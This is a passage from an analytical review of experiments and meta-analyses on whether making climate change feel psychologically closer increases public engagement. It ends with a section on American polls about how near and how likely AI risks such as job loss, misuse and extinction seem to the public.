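Schuldt and colleagues concluded that localising climate change is unlikely to increase engagement by itself. Their experiments are weak evidence for that conclusion, because participants learned about damage to a foreign country that a map had made seem closer, rather than about damage near their own homes. An American could easily underestimate the distance to the Maldives and still feel that the islands' problems had nothing to do with them.

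The experiment that measured policy support had 251 participants. If the two groups were the same size, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.35, and could easily have missed a smaller one.

In 2020, Yang and colleagues repeated the map task with two samples of students in Singapore, 401 people in total. FORRT's *Does reduced psychological distance increase climate engagement?*, a page in a public catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The map again changed how far away the islands seemed, by about 0.4 standard deviations in each sample, close to the American result. But it did not make the students think more concretely. This fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that moving an activity to another city barely changes how abstractly people think about it. So a map can reliably make a place seem closer, but it is doubtful that this has further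 effects.

### Connecting the harm to personal experience

In *‘Going the distance’?*, Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024) told 349 French students about either immediate or distant consequences of climate change. To try to strengthen the usual message, they then asked some of the students to relate those consequences to their own direct experience.

Reading about immediate consequences made climate change feel closer only to the students who also connected them to their own lives. Those students also saw more risk, reacted more emotionally and were more engaged in cutting emissions. Their lower felt distance statistically accounted for these differences. This suggests that many messages about nearby harms fail because readers don't connect those harms to their own lives.

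The result is promising, but recalling a frightening heatwave brings back the fear and provides evidence that the warning is true, as well as reducing felt distance. These effects tend to change together, so a statistical analysis of felt distance can't fully separate them. The exercise was also meant to strengthen whichever distance the text suggested, so some of the gap between groups may come from students who read about distant consequences and came to feel that those consequences were even farther away.

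The method also depends on people having a relevant experience to connect the warning to. It should work best with those who have lived through a flood or a drought, but they may be the people who least need a message about how near the danger is.

Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026), in *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?*, ran further experiments that presented climate change as closer socially and in time, with inconsistent effects on felt distance. In the American experiment by Sinclair and colleagues, exercises about the future did not reduce felt distance. Messages can make climate change feel closer, but not reliably, and usually by less than half a standard deviation.

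### From feeling closer to acting

Keller and colleagues found only three studies in which a treatment both reduced felt distance and increased people's intentions to act. One was the Australian video experiment, and another was the earlier Canadian timeline study, whose result is encouraging because the study kept the harm the same. The third tested text and images on 152 British residents and had one of the largest effects on felt distance in the review, at d = 0.90. Other experiments, including the one with 508 Britons in the table, changed felt distance but found no difference in intentions.

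In Shrum's letter-writing experiment with 1,879 Americans, participants who wrote to a future generation felt closer to 2050 than those who wrote an essay about climate change. Both tasks raised willingness to donate, so people didn't need to feel as close to the future as the letter-writers did to become more generous.

Surveys and experiments can give different results even within one project, as they did in Fesenfeld and Rinscheid's study of 9,102 Germans and Americans. In the survey, people who saw climate change as a serious problem today were more supportive of a general policy to cut emissions, though not of costly measures aimed at meat and fossil-fuel cars. In the experiment, participants who read about near impacts were about as supportive of climate policy as those who read about distant ones. If the groups were equal in size, this comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting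 an effect as small as d = 0.07. The result is therefore strong evidence that this particular text made very little difference, but the researchers didn't directly check how distant climate change felt to participants, so they couldn't say why.

According to Lab Manager's *Most People Feel ‘Psychologically Close’ to Climate Change*, 25 of the 30 experiments that van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed did not show that reducing distance increased climate action. But counting successes is a poor way to detect a small effect. The median experiment in Keller and colleagues' list had 330 participants. If the true effect were d = 0.06, only about 8 percent of two-group experiments of that size would find a significant increase.

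### The 2026 meta-analyses

A meta-analysis avoids this problem by averaging the effects themselves. Langlais and colleagues carried out two in 2026, one of surveys and one of experiments, and registered their plans in advance.

| | Surveys | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 40 | 34 |
| Effect sizes | 82 | 84 |
| Participants | 36,305 | 57,855 |
| Average result | r = -0.24 | r = 0.03 |
| Variation between studies | High | Moderate to high |

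The survey and experimental results have opposite signs because the surveys measured distance and the experiments tried to reduce it. In the surveys, people who felt farther from climate change tended to do less about it. With a link of that strength, about 58 of every 100 people who feel closer to climate change than the typical person also do more about it than the typical person, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. In the experiments, trying to reduce distance had almost no effect on action.

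An r of 0.03 is equivalent to a d of about 0.06. If support for a carbon tax were measured on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be a gain of about 1.5 points.

A single experiment would need roughly 8,700 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.06. Only two of the 51 experiments in Keller and colleagues' list were that large, so researchers could argue for years about conflicting results that were mostly due to chance.

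Publication bias does not seem to have distorted these averages much. Langlais and colleagues checked for it and confirmed both results, and whether a study had been published did not help explain why results varied. In the research on distance and abstraction, by contrast, correcting for missing studies removed a large part of the published effect.

The effect of closer messages did not vary detectably with a country's vulnerability to climate change, or with the year researchers collected the data, in either meta-analysis. There was therefore no sign that closer messages work better where the danger is greater.

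In the surveys, felt distance was more strongly related to mitigation than to adaptation. We would expect the opposite if feeling close to a threat makes people protect themselves. Scepticism about climate change may explain the difference. Sceptics tend to give answers that count as distant and to oppose emissions cuts, but those in fire-prone suburbs still have good reason to clear their gutters. If this explanation is right, part of the relationship between distance and mitigation comes from scepticism, and a message that only made climate change feel closer would not increase mitigation as much as the surveys suggest.

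In the experiments, messages that tried to reduce several kinds of distance had a stronger effect than messages that tried to reduce one. The messages that change the most distances are also the most likely to change the kind of harm and how severe it seems, so the stronger effect may not come only from making climate change feel closer overall, though that is the simplest interpretation. For example, a message about a flood that threatens the reader's own street next year differs in more than distance from one about a foreign flood in 2080.

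### Weak messages or a weak cause

Distance may have little influence on action, and the survey result may mostly reflect other differences between people. But a rough calculation, which does not come from Langlais and colleagues, shows that the two averages do not prove this.

Suppose that the survey relationship of 0.24 between feeling closer to climate change and acting on it is entirely causal, and that a message makes climate change feel closer by d = 0.4, a fairly large effect compared with those in the experiments above. That effect is equivalent to an r of about 0.20, and multiplying it by 0.24 gives an expected effect on action of only about r = 0.05. An experiment would need around 3,500 people to detect it reliably.

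So even under assumptions that favour the strategy, the experiments should have found very small effects. Reducing felt distance by about d = 0.25 would be enough to produce the actual average effect of 0.03, and several of the messages in the table reduced it by about that much or less.

But a less favourable account also fits the same average. If messages reduce felt distance by d = 0.5 and only half of the survey relationship is causal, the expected effect on action is again about r = 0.03. Unless researchers know how much the messages changed felt distance, they can't tell whether the messages were weak and felt distance is a moderately strong cause of action, or the messages were stronger and it is a weak cause.

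The calculation treats a change in feeling after a few minutes of reading as equivalent to a lasting difference between people, although someone who has felt close to climate change for ten years has had much more time to act on that feeling. It also assumes that the message affects action only by changing felt distance. The total effect will be larger if the message has other benefits, such as suggesting something useful to do. Errors in measuring felt distance would make the prediction too low, but treating the whole survey relationship as causal probably makes it too high, since scepticism explains some of that relationship.

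In the Maldives experiment, the map changed felt distance by about 0.33 standard deviations among the people whose policy support the researchers measured. On the favourable assumption, their support should have risen by only about 0.08 standard deviations. An experiment with that many participants would have had less than a one in ten chance of detecting such a rise, so the lack of a detected increase is very weak evidence about whether closeness matters.

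The positive experiments found larger effects on intentions than their changes in felt distance predict. With 152 people in two equal groups, the British experiment would need a difference in intentions of about d = 0.32 to reach significance. Its change in felt distance predicts about 0.22, even if the survey relationship is wholly causal. The Australian video would need a difference of 0.22, and its change in felt distance predicts no more than 0.11. Intentions may be more sensitive to felt distance than the average outcome in the surveys, or chance may have inflated these results. The materials may also have persuaded people in other ways, for instance by providing better evidence that climate change is dangerous.

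Whether the messages are weak or felt distance is a weak cause of action matters to a campaigner only if much stronger messages are available. Living with regular floods was associated with a difference in felt distance of about 0.6 standard deviations. A message that somehow reduced felt distance by that much would raise action by about 0.14 standard deviations on the favourable assumption. That would be worthwhile if the message were cheap and reached millions of people, but it would not make an indifferent public active.

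Langlais and colleagues are more hopeful about personal intentions. Their exploratory analyses suggest that, under the best conditions, reducing distance could produce an effect above r = 0.10 (at least d = 0.2). An experiment would need only about 780 people to detect an effect of that size. But when researchers search many combinations of conditions for the best one, some will usually look good partly by luck, so the estimate needs to be tested in a new experiment under those conditions before campaigners can rely on it.

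Because people often don't carry out their intentions, Langlais and colleagues recommend combining messages that make climate change feel closer with methods aimed at the behaviour itself. For example, a warning about local heatwaves might come with an appointment for a home energy assessment. If the combination worked, researchers would still need to test the appointment alone, since it might have been enough.

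The results also support the view that felt distance is a stable belief, which would explain why one short message changes so little. People may come to feel closer to climate change over years of news coverage, conversations and hot summers, and experiments that last a few minutes can't show what sustained exposure would do. Long campaigns are therefore worth testing, though these results are not evidence that they work.

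### How other climate messages compare

A small effect would be a stronger argument against messages that make climate change feel closer if other messages did much better. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark. The researchers first ran five replications of experiments on three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 participants in total, and found limited evidence that the messages persuaded people. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies together on 13,544 Americans.

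Six of the ten messages improved several attitudes, by between 1 and 4 percentage points. None increased donations to environmental causes. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25, the average effect in the distance experiments would be a gain of 1.5 points, towards the lower end of that range. The comparison is approximate, because the standard deviation is an assumption and Langlais and colleagues' average covers intentions and behaviour as well as attitudes. Still, it suggests that messages meant to make climate change feel closer are at best about as effective as other climate messages, and that short climate messages of any kind do not change people's views much.

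The donation result matches earlier distance experiments, which also failed to increase tree planting or carbon-offset donations. Voelkel and colleagues conclude that messages alone are unlikely to change behaviour that takes money or effort. That would apply equally to messages meant to make climate change feel closer.

Their megastudy also shows how hard it is to learn why a message works. The most effective messages changed several beliefs and feelings that might have explained their effects, so the researchers could not tell which were responsible.

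Because researchers can rarely change one feeling without changing others, Keller and colleagues conclude that it is more practical to study what researchers can control, such as where the flood they describe happens or when a policy starts. Researchers can then attribute the result to the place or the date, whatever people felt about it. This is usually what a campaigner needs to know. A charity choosing between a photograph of the local river and one of a river abroad can test both on its own supporters to see which raises more money, without a theory of distance.

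The results of such a test may differ between audiences. Voelkel and colleagues found that their messages worked about equally well across party lines, but the results of the distance experiments varied more than chance would explain. An average effect close to zero can include some messages that help and others that do harm.

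## When closer messages lower support or divide the audience

Warnings that local climate messages "backfire" can refer to three different outcomes. The first is no effect on support, as in the Maldives experiment, where the map made the islands seem closer but policy support did not change. A campaign with this result has wasted its money but done no damage. The second is a subgroup reversal, in which a message lowers support among some people, such as conservatives, while the rest respond well or not at all. The third is an average reversal, in which the message leaves the audience as a whole less concerned or less supportive than people who never saw it. A campaigner can deal with a subgroup reversal by choosing the audience carefully, but shouldn't send a message that causes an average reversal.

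An experiment in Norway also found no effect. Kyselá and colleagues asked 1,714 people how far they agreed with using public funds to reduce an environmental risk. The question had eight versions, which varied the timing, the place that would benefit and whether the risk was climate change or air pollution. Heinz and colleagues report that, for climate change, people agreed about equally whether the money would reduce the risk nationally or globally. If half the sample answered about climate change, the comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.19. A campaign that stressed the benefits to Norway would have neither gained nor lost much support by doing so.

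### How many reversals to expect by chance

Suppose that near messages raise support by d = 0.06, the average from the 2026 meta-analysis, and that an experiment divides 330 people into two equal groups. In about 29 of every 100 such experiments, the group that reads the near message will by chance be less supportive than the other group. That negative result will be statistically significant in fewer than 1 of every 100 experiments.

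But researchers usually make several comparisons. An experiment that measures three outcomes in four groups of people makes 12. If distance had no effect on anyone and the comparisons were independent, about 26 percent of such experiments would find at least one significant reversal. That would be 13 of the 51 experiments in Keller and colleagues' review. The true number would be lower because the comparisons aren't independent. People who support a carbon tax, for example, also tend to support other climate policies. Even so, we should expect a few reversals in single subgroups if closer messages do almost nothing.

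Small samples also make chance results look large. In a study that Keller and colleagues list, Fox and colleagues had 190 American students play a video game about either near or distant impacts. With that sample, a difference has to reach about d = 0.29, nearly five times the average effect, to be significant. An advantage of that size for either version would justify repeating the experiment but wouldn't be enough to justify redesigning a campaign.

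The results of distance experiments vary more than chance alone would produce. Some messages probably do lower concern or support, and the best way to identify them is to see which reversals recur in new samples.

### Flood maps that lower concern

The strongest evidence that closer messages can lower concern on average comes from flood maps. Mildenberger, Lubell and Hummel (2019) surveyed 2,201 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area and showed a random subset a map of their own zip code with the sea one metre higher. The 2035 Initiative's *Top-down maps of sea-level rise can undermine public concern* reports that people who saw the map were less concerned about sea-level rise than people who didn't. The drop was mainly among those who accept climate science. It was smaller in zip codes facing extreme flooding, but many people in areas where some flooding is likely also became less concerned.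 Willingness to pay for adaptation did not fall.

One explanation is that a precise map shows many people that they are safe. In a zip code with 1,000 homes, for example, all the residents might have heard that the bay is rising and put their own chance of being flooded at 40 percent. The map shows water reaching 100 homes. If everyone believes it, residents of those 100 homes become more worried, residents of the other 900 become less worried, and the average estimate falls from 40 percent to 10 without anyone being in denial. This explanation also fits the finding about people who accept climate science, since sceptics had less concern to lose.

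*Unintended consequences of using maps to communicate sea-level rise* (Mildenberger, Sahn and colleagues, 2024) tested it with maps that marked each person's own house. The survey covered 1,243 people in California, Florida, New Jersey and Virginia who lived close to the line the sea may reach by 2100. *Sea-level rise maps can decrease risk perceptions in coastal communities* (Mildenberger, Marlon and colleagues) reports the effect sizes. Among people just outside the line, the map lowered expectations of personal harm by 0.50 points on a 4-point scale (0.58 standard deviations), as the explanation predicts. But expectations also fell by 0.33 points (0.37 standard deviations) among people whose houses were under water on the map.

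These people may still have found the map reassuring. They lived near the edge of the flood zone, so the map showed dry streets nearby, and the flooding it showed was for 2100. Someone who had vaguely expected to be flooded within 20 years could reasonably feel relieved.

The date can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also told some of the Californians how much sea-level rise would lengthen local commutes by about the same date, and this made them expect more personal harm, even though few of today's commuters will be driving to work in 2100. Perhaps residents had already imagined their homes flooding, so the map could only reassure them, but had never thought about the roads. The 2035 Initiative similarly suggests of the earlier study that maps draw attention to private property and away from shared infrastructure.

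The maps did not reduce support for adaptation. Residents inside the flood zone who saw a map were more in favour of increased flood insurance, but not of costlier measures such as limits on development. The maps also made people no more willing to contribute themselves. These results fit poorly with the theory behind local campaigns, which is that closeness raises concern and concern leads to action. Concern fell while support for some policies rose, possibly because people could see from the map what their neighbourhood would need.

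Personal concern has therefore fallen in two experiments, but some of the same researchers ran both, and Californians made up all of the first sample and 59 percent of the second. Palm and Bolsen's *‘Sea-level rise won’t affect my house’* also found that flood maps failed to sway coastal residents in Florida. But *Communicating Climate Change Oceanically* (Velautham, Ranney and Brow, 2019) found that information about sea-level rise increased acceptance of global warming. The problem may therefore be specific to maps of people's own surroundings, which the 2014 guide from CRED and ecoAmerica recommended to communicators.

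### Fear and the belief that one can act

A second explanation for backfire is defensive coping, in which frightened people who see no way to respond avoid the subject. Brügger and colleagues suggested that some homeowners might do this. The usual remedy is to offer a solution so that people feel able to respond.

Interviews suggest that some people do cope this way. Keller and colleagues describe residents of a flood-prone area who deliberately thought of climate change as distant because its consequences were overwhelming. Guillard, Fleury-Bahi and Navarro (2021) showed 286 French residents videos that presented climate change as near or distant, then measured their coping strategies. The videos changed how distant climate change felt by about d = 0.55, a large effect for this literature. But the researchers did not vary how much people could do about the threat, so the experiment can't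 show whether closeness leads to avoidance when people can do little.

A better test would vary both how near the threat is and whether a solution is offered. Chu and Yang ran a similar test, giving 1,282 Americans texts about near or distant impacts or solutions. But the texts barely changed how distant climate change felt, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of frightening people with a nearby danger.

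There is also evidence against this explanation. According to Heinz and colleagues, studies have found that people feel less powerful and less responsible when the effects of climate change are far away. Bringing the effects closer could therefore increase people's sense of efficacy. For example, a homeowner can clear a local drain but can't do much about a flood in Pakistan.

Fear does not always discourage people. In *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* (2025), Zhang, Xu and McCauley describe an experiment that varied both people's fear of global warming and the strength of the arguments for buying greener products. Strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones only when people were moderately afraid. Surveys of climate anxiety have had mixed results. In one, anxious people reported more environmental behaviour three weeks later.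 In others, anxiety was unrelated to personal emissions or was linked to less involvement in collective campaigns.

Zhang and colleagues had some Texans read about the Smokehouse Creek fire, which burned in Texas in February 2024, and then asked whether they would share a post about eating less meat and dairy. Reading about the fire made people more anxious, and anxious people were more willing to share. But when the researchers controlled for anxiety, those who had read about the fire were less willing to share than the control group. The researchers suspect that the scale of the fire made a change of diet seem pointless, but this is untested because they did not measure efficacy after the reading.

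### Adapting instead of cutting emissions

Messages about local harm may also shift people's attention from mitigation to adaptation. A Californian who reads about the state's drought may think of replacing the lawn with gravel, which saves water but does almost nothing to limit warming.

*The Response of Different Audiences to Place-based Communication* (Halperin and Walton, 2015) describes an experiment that measured Californians' willingness to act. Participants read about the role of climate change in their own drought, about climate change and droughts worldwide, or nothing. The published version (2018) had 655 participants, and Keller and colleagues cite it as their example of an experiment in which reducing distance led to less environmental action and policy support. They also note that the texts differed in the behaviour they described as well as the impacts, so distance alone may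 not explain the fall. The drought was also unusually severe, and people who had already spent years saving water may have felt they were doing their share.

Other evidence for a shift towards adaptation is thin. Haden and colleagues used a survey of 162 Californian farmers to support the idea that worry about the global climate leads farmers to cut emissions, while worry about local water and heat leads them to adapt. But Brügger and colleagues found in surveys in Britain and Switzerland that people who support one kind of action usually support the other. In the surveys that Langlais and colleagues pooled, felt closeness was more strongly related to mitigation than to adaptation, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

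Distant victims can also attract more help because they seem to need it more. In a study that Keller and colleagues review, people divided climate funds between countries. Some gave more to nearby countries they identified with, while others gave more to the farthest country, which may have seemed the most vulnerable. Heinz and colleagues add that people often assume environmental damage is worse in distant places. A distant message may therefore do better than a local one even if the local one put nobody off.

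### People who value power and status

The best-known subgroup reversal concerns personal values. In *Local is not always better*, Schoenefeld and McCauley (2015) asked 99 Vermont residents to rate the importance of 56 values, including self-transcendent ones such as equality and self-enhancing ones such as power. One group then read about local impacts, including a 2008 flash flood in the town of Ripton, another read about global impacts, including the 2010 floods in Pakistan, and a control group read about neither.

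On average, what people read made no difference to how important they considered climate change, what they were willing to do about it or which policies they supported. But the local text had opposite effects depending on how much people valued power, which was measured on a scale from -1 to 7. According to the researchers' model, a resident who valued power two points more than average would rate the importance of climate change about 1 point lower, on a scale from 1 to 5, after reading the local text than a similar resident in the control group. A resident who valued power two points less than average would rate it about 1.2 points higher than a similar resident in the control group.

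Schoenefeld and McCauley suggest that people who value control played down local damage because they found it too threatening. The researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting an appeal to self-interest to work best on people who value personal gain. Only 30 people read the local text. The researchers also began with four values and dropped two that predicted nothing, which made a chance pattern more likely.

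McCauley later repeated the test with Zhang and Xu on 472 Texans, a larger and more politically diverse sample. Everyone read a passage about extreme weather. For some it included Hurricane Imelda, which hit Texas in 2019, and for others Cyclone Idai, which hit Africa the same year. The table shows how the effect of the local text, compared with the control group, changed with each extra point people gave to self-enhancing values. A negative number is a reversal like the one found in Vermont.

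| Outcome | Vermont, 99 people (plausible range) | Texas, 472 people (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (Vermont) or perceived risk (Texas) | -0.53 (-0.94 to -0.12) | 0.13 (-0.16 to 0.41) |
| Willingness to act | -0.28 (-0.48 to -0.08) | 0.02 (-0.10 to 0.14) |
| Policy support | -0.45 (-0.82 to -0.08) | 0.06 (-0.12 to 0.24) |

The reversal did not recur in the Texan study, and its range for policy support excludes the original estimate. The two studies used somewhat different scales, and the Texan texts differed only in a single example. The local text also did not make climate change feel closer, perhaps because many participants already felt close to it and 45 percent had been through a hurricane. So we can't tell from this study how people who value power would react if climate change felt closer. But the original claim was about giving such people local information, and the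 Texan study, the larger of the two, found no sign that this does harm.

Zhang and colleagues still think closeness provokes some resistance in this group. In Texas, people who felt closer to climate change saw more risk and supported more policies, but this link was weaker among those with self-enhancing values. The link did not reverse, though, and it comes from a survey measure that partly reflects doubt about climate change.

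### Liberals and conservatives

Some communicators recommend local messages because they might reach people who resist other climate messages. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Proven Principles of Effective Climate Change Communication* gives this advice for Americans who identify with groups that have historically doubted climate change. If the advice is right, local messages should narrow the political divide.

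Several American experiments suggest that local messages can increase concern about climate change and support for action. *For Action on the Climate, Keep Your Messages Local* (2015), from the Center for Public Interest Communications, describes one by Wiest, Raymond and Clawson, in which 198 people at a university in Indiana watched a video about future impacts either in Indiana or abroad. Those who saw the local impacts were more than twice as likely to call climate change a "very serious" problem for Indiana. Among Republicans and Independents, the local videos also increased willingness to change their behaviour and support for making climate change a priority for the state government. There were four videos, so only about 50 people saw each one, and only some of those were Republicans.

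Some of the videos in the same experiment also mentioned benefits, such as a longer growing season, and these made climate change seem less serious to supporters of every party. This is a risk for local messages, because a campaign that gets people thinking about the effects on their own state makes it easier for opponents to bring up the benefits.

Chu and Yang (2018), in *Taking climate change here and now*, tested 1,086 American adults. Liberals and conservatives differed less in how they saw climate change when the impact was nearby and familiar than when it was distant and unfamiliar. Some of that reduction may therefore be due to familiarity rather than distance. Environmental values and cultural worldview influenced people's support for policy as much in one case as in the other.

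Hart and Nisbet's study of a "boomerang effect" also supports making climate change feel closer, because messages about distant victims widened the divide between the parties. Sightline's *Climate change in my back yard* (2011) used the study to urge campaigners to stop talking about polar bears and future generations.

A message can narrow the divide between liberals and conservatives without raising total support. If the two groups are equal in size, and support falls from 80 to 75 among liberals and rises from 40 to 45 among conservatives, the divide shrinks by 10 points but total support stays the same. To know whether a local message persuades conservatives, researchers have to compare conservatives who saw it with conservatives who saw no message.

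Later results are less encouraging. In *Their Economy and Our Health* (2020), Chu and Yang analysed answers from about 850 Americans who had watched videos about near or distant economic or health impacts. Distance by itself hardly changed the link between ideology and policy support. It mattered only in combination with the topic, so the researchers' follow-up did not reproduce their earlier finding of a simple distance effect. Zhang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which making climate change seem closer increased perceived risk among liberals and moderates but not among conservatives, which would widen the divide.

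For conservatives, the kind of distance may matter more than closeness in general. In an experiment by Rickard, Yang and Schuldt, students in New York State and Singapore read that the climate would depart from its historical range in 2020, 2047 or 2066, in either New York City or Singapore. Zhang and colleagues report that American conservatives supported climate policy most when the change was near in place but distant in time. Only 193 of the students were in New York State, about 32 per message, and not all of them were conservative. The result is suggestive at best, but it gives reason not to assume that an early date and a local setting have the same effect.

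*How Psychological Distance shapes Americans’ Climate Change Preferences* varied each kind of distance separately and found something similar with 700 Republicans. Disasters that affected people in their own social group made their attitudes 2 to 5 percentage points more favourable to climate action. Place, time and likelihood generally made no clear difference.

Larger studies have found little difference between the parties. The house-by-house flood maps lowered personal concern equally among 667 Democrats and 238 Republicans, although only Republicans became less concerned about their community and people farther away. The messages in the 2026 megastudy worked about equally well across party lines, though most were not designed to change how distant climate change feels. Ideology probably affects how people respond to some local messages, but nobody has shown that making climate change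 feel closer reliably reduces the divide between the parties.

### Combining closeness with norms or anxiety

Soliman and colleagues found that making the consequences of climate change seem closer worked only when combined with a message about social norms, meaning what other people do or approve of. This makes sense if people need to believe both that the problem is urgent and that their own effort will make a difference. However, showing that one message works only alongside another takes about four times as many participants as detecting an effect of the same size in a simple two-group experiment. Until a much larger study repeats the result, campaigners should treat it as a promising idea.

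Zhang and colleagues propose replacing local information with personal memories. In their second experiment, they recruited conservative, moderate and liberal Texans, 414 in all, who each did one of three tasks. One group wrote about a time when climate change had made them anxious, another read and summarised the passage about the Texas wildfire, and a control group wrote about their evening routine. Recalling a personal experience raised anxiety more than reading about the fire did. Among the 159 conservatives, only recalling a personal experience clearly raised anxiety.

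People who were more anxious saw greater risk, supported more policies and were more willing to share the post about food. They also did more of a tedious number-checking task that earned 20 cents a page for a Texan environmental group. Anxiety was more strongly linked to perceived risk and policy support among conservatives, so there was no sign that it made them resist.

But the researchers assigned people to writing tasks, not to levels of anxiety. Someone who already cares about the climate will probably both feel more anxious after any reminder of it and check more pages of numbers. People who have just described an anxious moment may also report more anxiety because they can tell the study is about anxiety. The experiment is good evidence that the exercise makes people say they are anxious, and weaker evidence that the anxiety makes them act.

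## How distant AI risk seems to the public and how soon experts expect it

Climate campaigners spent years trying to make climate change feel closer, even though many people, according to polls, didn't see it as distant. People warning the public about AI could make the same mistake. How likely they are to make it depends on whether they're warning about job loss, misuse or human extinction, since the same person may see one of these as close and another as remote. Most of the available polls are American.

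### Whether it will happen at all

Pollsters have asked more about how likely extinction is than about when it would happen or whom it would kill. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes YouGov's October 2025 survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens a similar question around the start of April. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June. Two more polls came out in September. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) covers Politico's, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the other.

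| Date | What pollsters asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| April 2026 | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% somewhat or very concerned |
| June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Mid-September 2026 | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
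| Late September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

A burst of alarming news beforehand may have raised the September figures, but it can't explain why the October figure is nearly twice the June one. Wording probably accounts for much of the spread. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent can reasonably be very concerned, so concern doesn't show how likely people think extinction is. A "moderate" chance may mean 20 percent to one person and 50 percent to another.

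Fewer people hold the extreme views. In the Politico poll, 17 percent of respondents were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, while 22 percent saw very little risk or none (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). So most Americans treat extinction as a real possibility, but it is unclear whether most think it will happen.

The public is much surer that AI will reduce the number of jobs. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 71 percent of respondents said AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, and 5 percent said it would lead to more.

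Misuse also worries more people than extinction does. In YouGov's April poll, 81 percent were concerned about misleading deepfakes, 72 percent about AI helping to create harmful weapons, and 45 percent about the end of the human race. Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which concerned them more, and 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

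### When people expect it

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, commissioned an online survey of 2,000 American adults, whose method is described in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute reports that 49 percent expected AI to reach the level of human experts within two years, and 49 percent expected superhuman AI within five. It calls the first group a majority, though it is just under half.

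YouGov's April poll suggests that the public expects much slower progress. YouGov asked people how AI compares with professionals at various tasks now and how it will compare in ten years. The table shows the share who thought AI was, or would be, better than the professionals.

| Task | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
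| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

Differences of two or three points could be due to chance, so for several of these tasks there is no sign that people expect much to change in a decade. It is hard to see how half the public could expect superhuman AI by 2030 while only 28 percent expect AI to outdo professional scientists by 2036. Asking when superhuman AI will arrive may lead people to assume that it will, while asking about surgery or driving may remind them of what AI gets wrong today. Many people probably have no settled view of the timing, so a campaigner can't assume that powerful AI seems either near or far to them.

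Both surveys concern what AI will be able to do, and there is less evidence about when people expect it to hurt anyone. Gallup (2026) and Bentley University asked about the next decade, and Semafor reports that nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in that time. Someone would give the same answer whether they expected layoffs next month or in nine years. None of these polls asked when misuse would do serious damage or when AI might end humanity, so commentators who say that extinction seems far off to the public are guessing.

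### Whom people expect it to harm

The evidence on social distance is better because pollsters have asked the same people about society and about themselves. YouGov's April poll shows a wide gap between the two sets of answers.

| Expected effect of AI | On the country or society | On the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| The effects will be negative | 46% | 28% |
| It will have "a lot" of effect | 61% | 19% |
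| It will reduce the number of jobs | 64% | 41% (in their own industry) |

The last figure covers only people with jobs, 36 percent of whom were concerned about losing theirs or having their hours or pay cut. Two other polls from the same spring had similar results. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 56 percent of voters thought AI hurts job creation in the United States and 30 percent thought it hurts their own lives. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70 percent of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year earlier. According to TechSpot, 30 percent of workers in that poll feared that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21 percent.

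Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor quoted by TechSpot, thinks workers find it easier to imagine jobs becoming scarce than losing their own. She may be right, but, as with flood risk, the gap between what people expect for others and for themselves doesn't prove it, because if AI eliminated one job in ten, nine in ten workers would keep theirs. Few people have direct experience to judge from. Only 2 percent told YouGov that they had already lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, and 74 percent knew nobody who had.

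Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) shows that more people expect AI to be bad for them personally over the next 20 years than expect it to be good. In YouGov's poll the two groups were about the same size, at 28 and 31 percent.

Extinction would kill everyone then alive, so it should seem as much a risk to oneself as to others. Yet 45 percent of YouGov's respondents were concerned that AI would end the human race, and only 19 percent expected it to affect their own lives a lot. At least 26 percent were therefore concerned about extinction without expecting a large personal effect. Some may think extinction is frightening but unlikely, or that it would come after their own deaths. Others may have thought of films when asked about extinction and of chatbots when asked about their own lives. A pollster could find out by asking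 whether people expect AI to kill them personally. None of these polls asked that, or whether the danger seems far away in space.

The Argument's pollsters think the danger "stays theoretical" for voters who don't see AI affecting their own lives. Only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. Voters also opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. This fits the pollsters' explanation, but AI's low ranking could also be because voters could name only two issues, even if AI was their third-biggest worry. The poll was run before the September warnings, so the 6 percent may be out of date.

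### How soon experts expect powerful AI

Campaigners who tell a coastal town that the sea is already flooding its streets are choosing which accepted fact to emphasise. They can do much the same with AI by pointing to deepfakes or to people who have lost work. But "AI could kill us all within a few years" is a forecast as well as a way of presenting the danger, and experts disagree about it.

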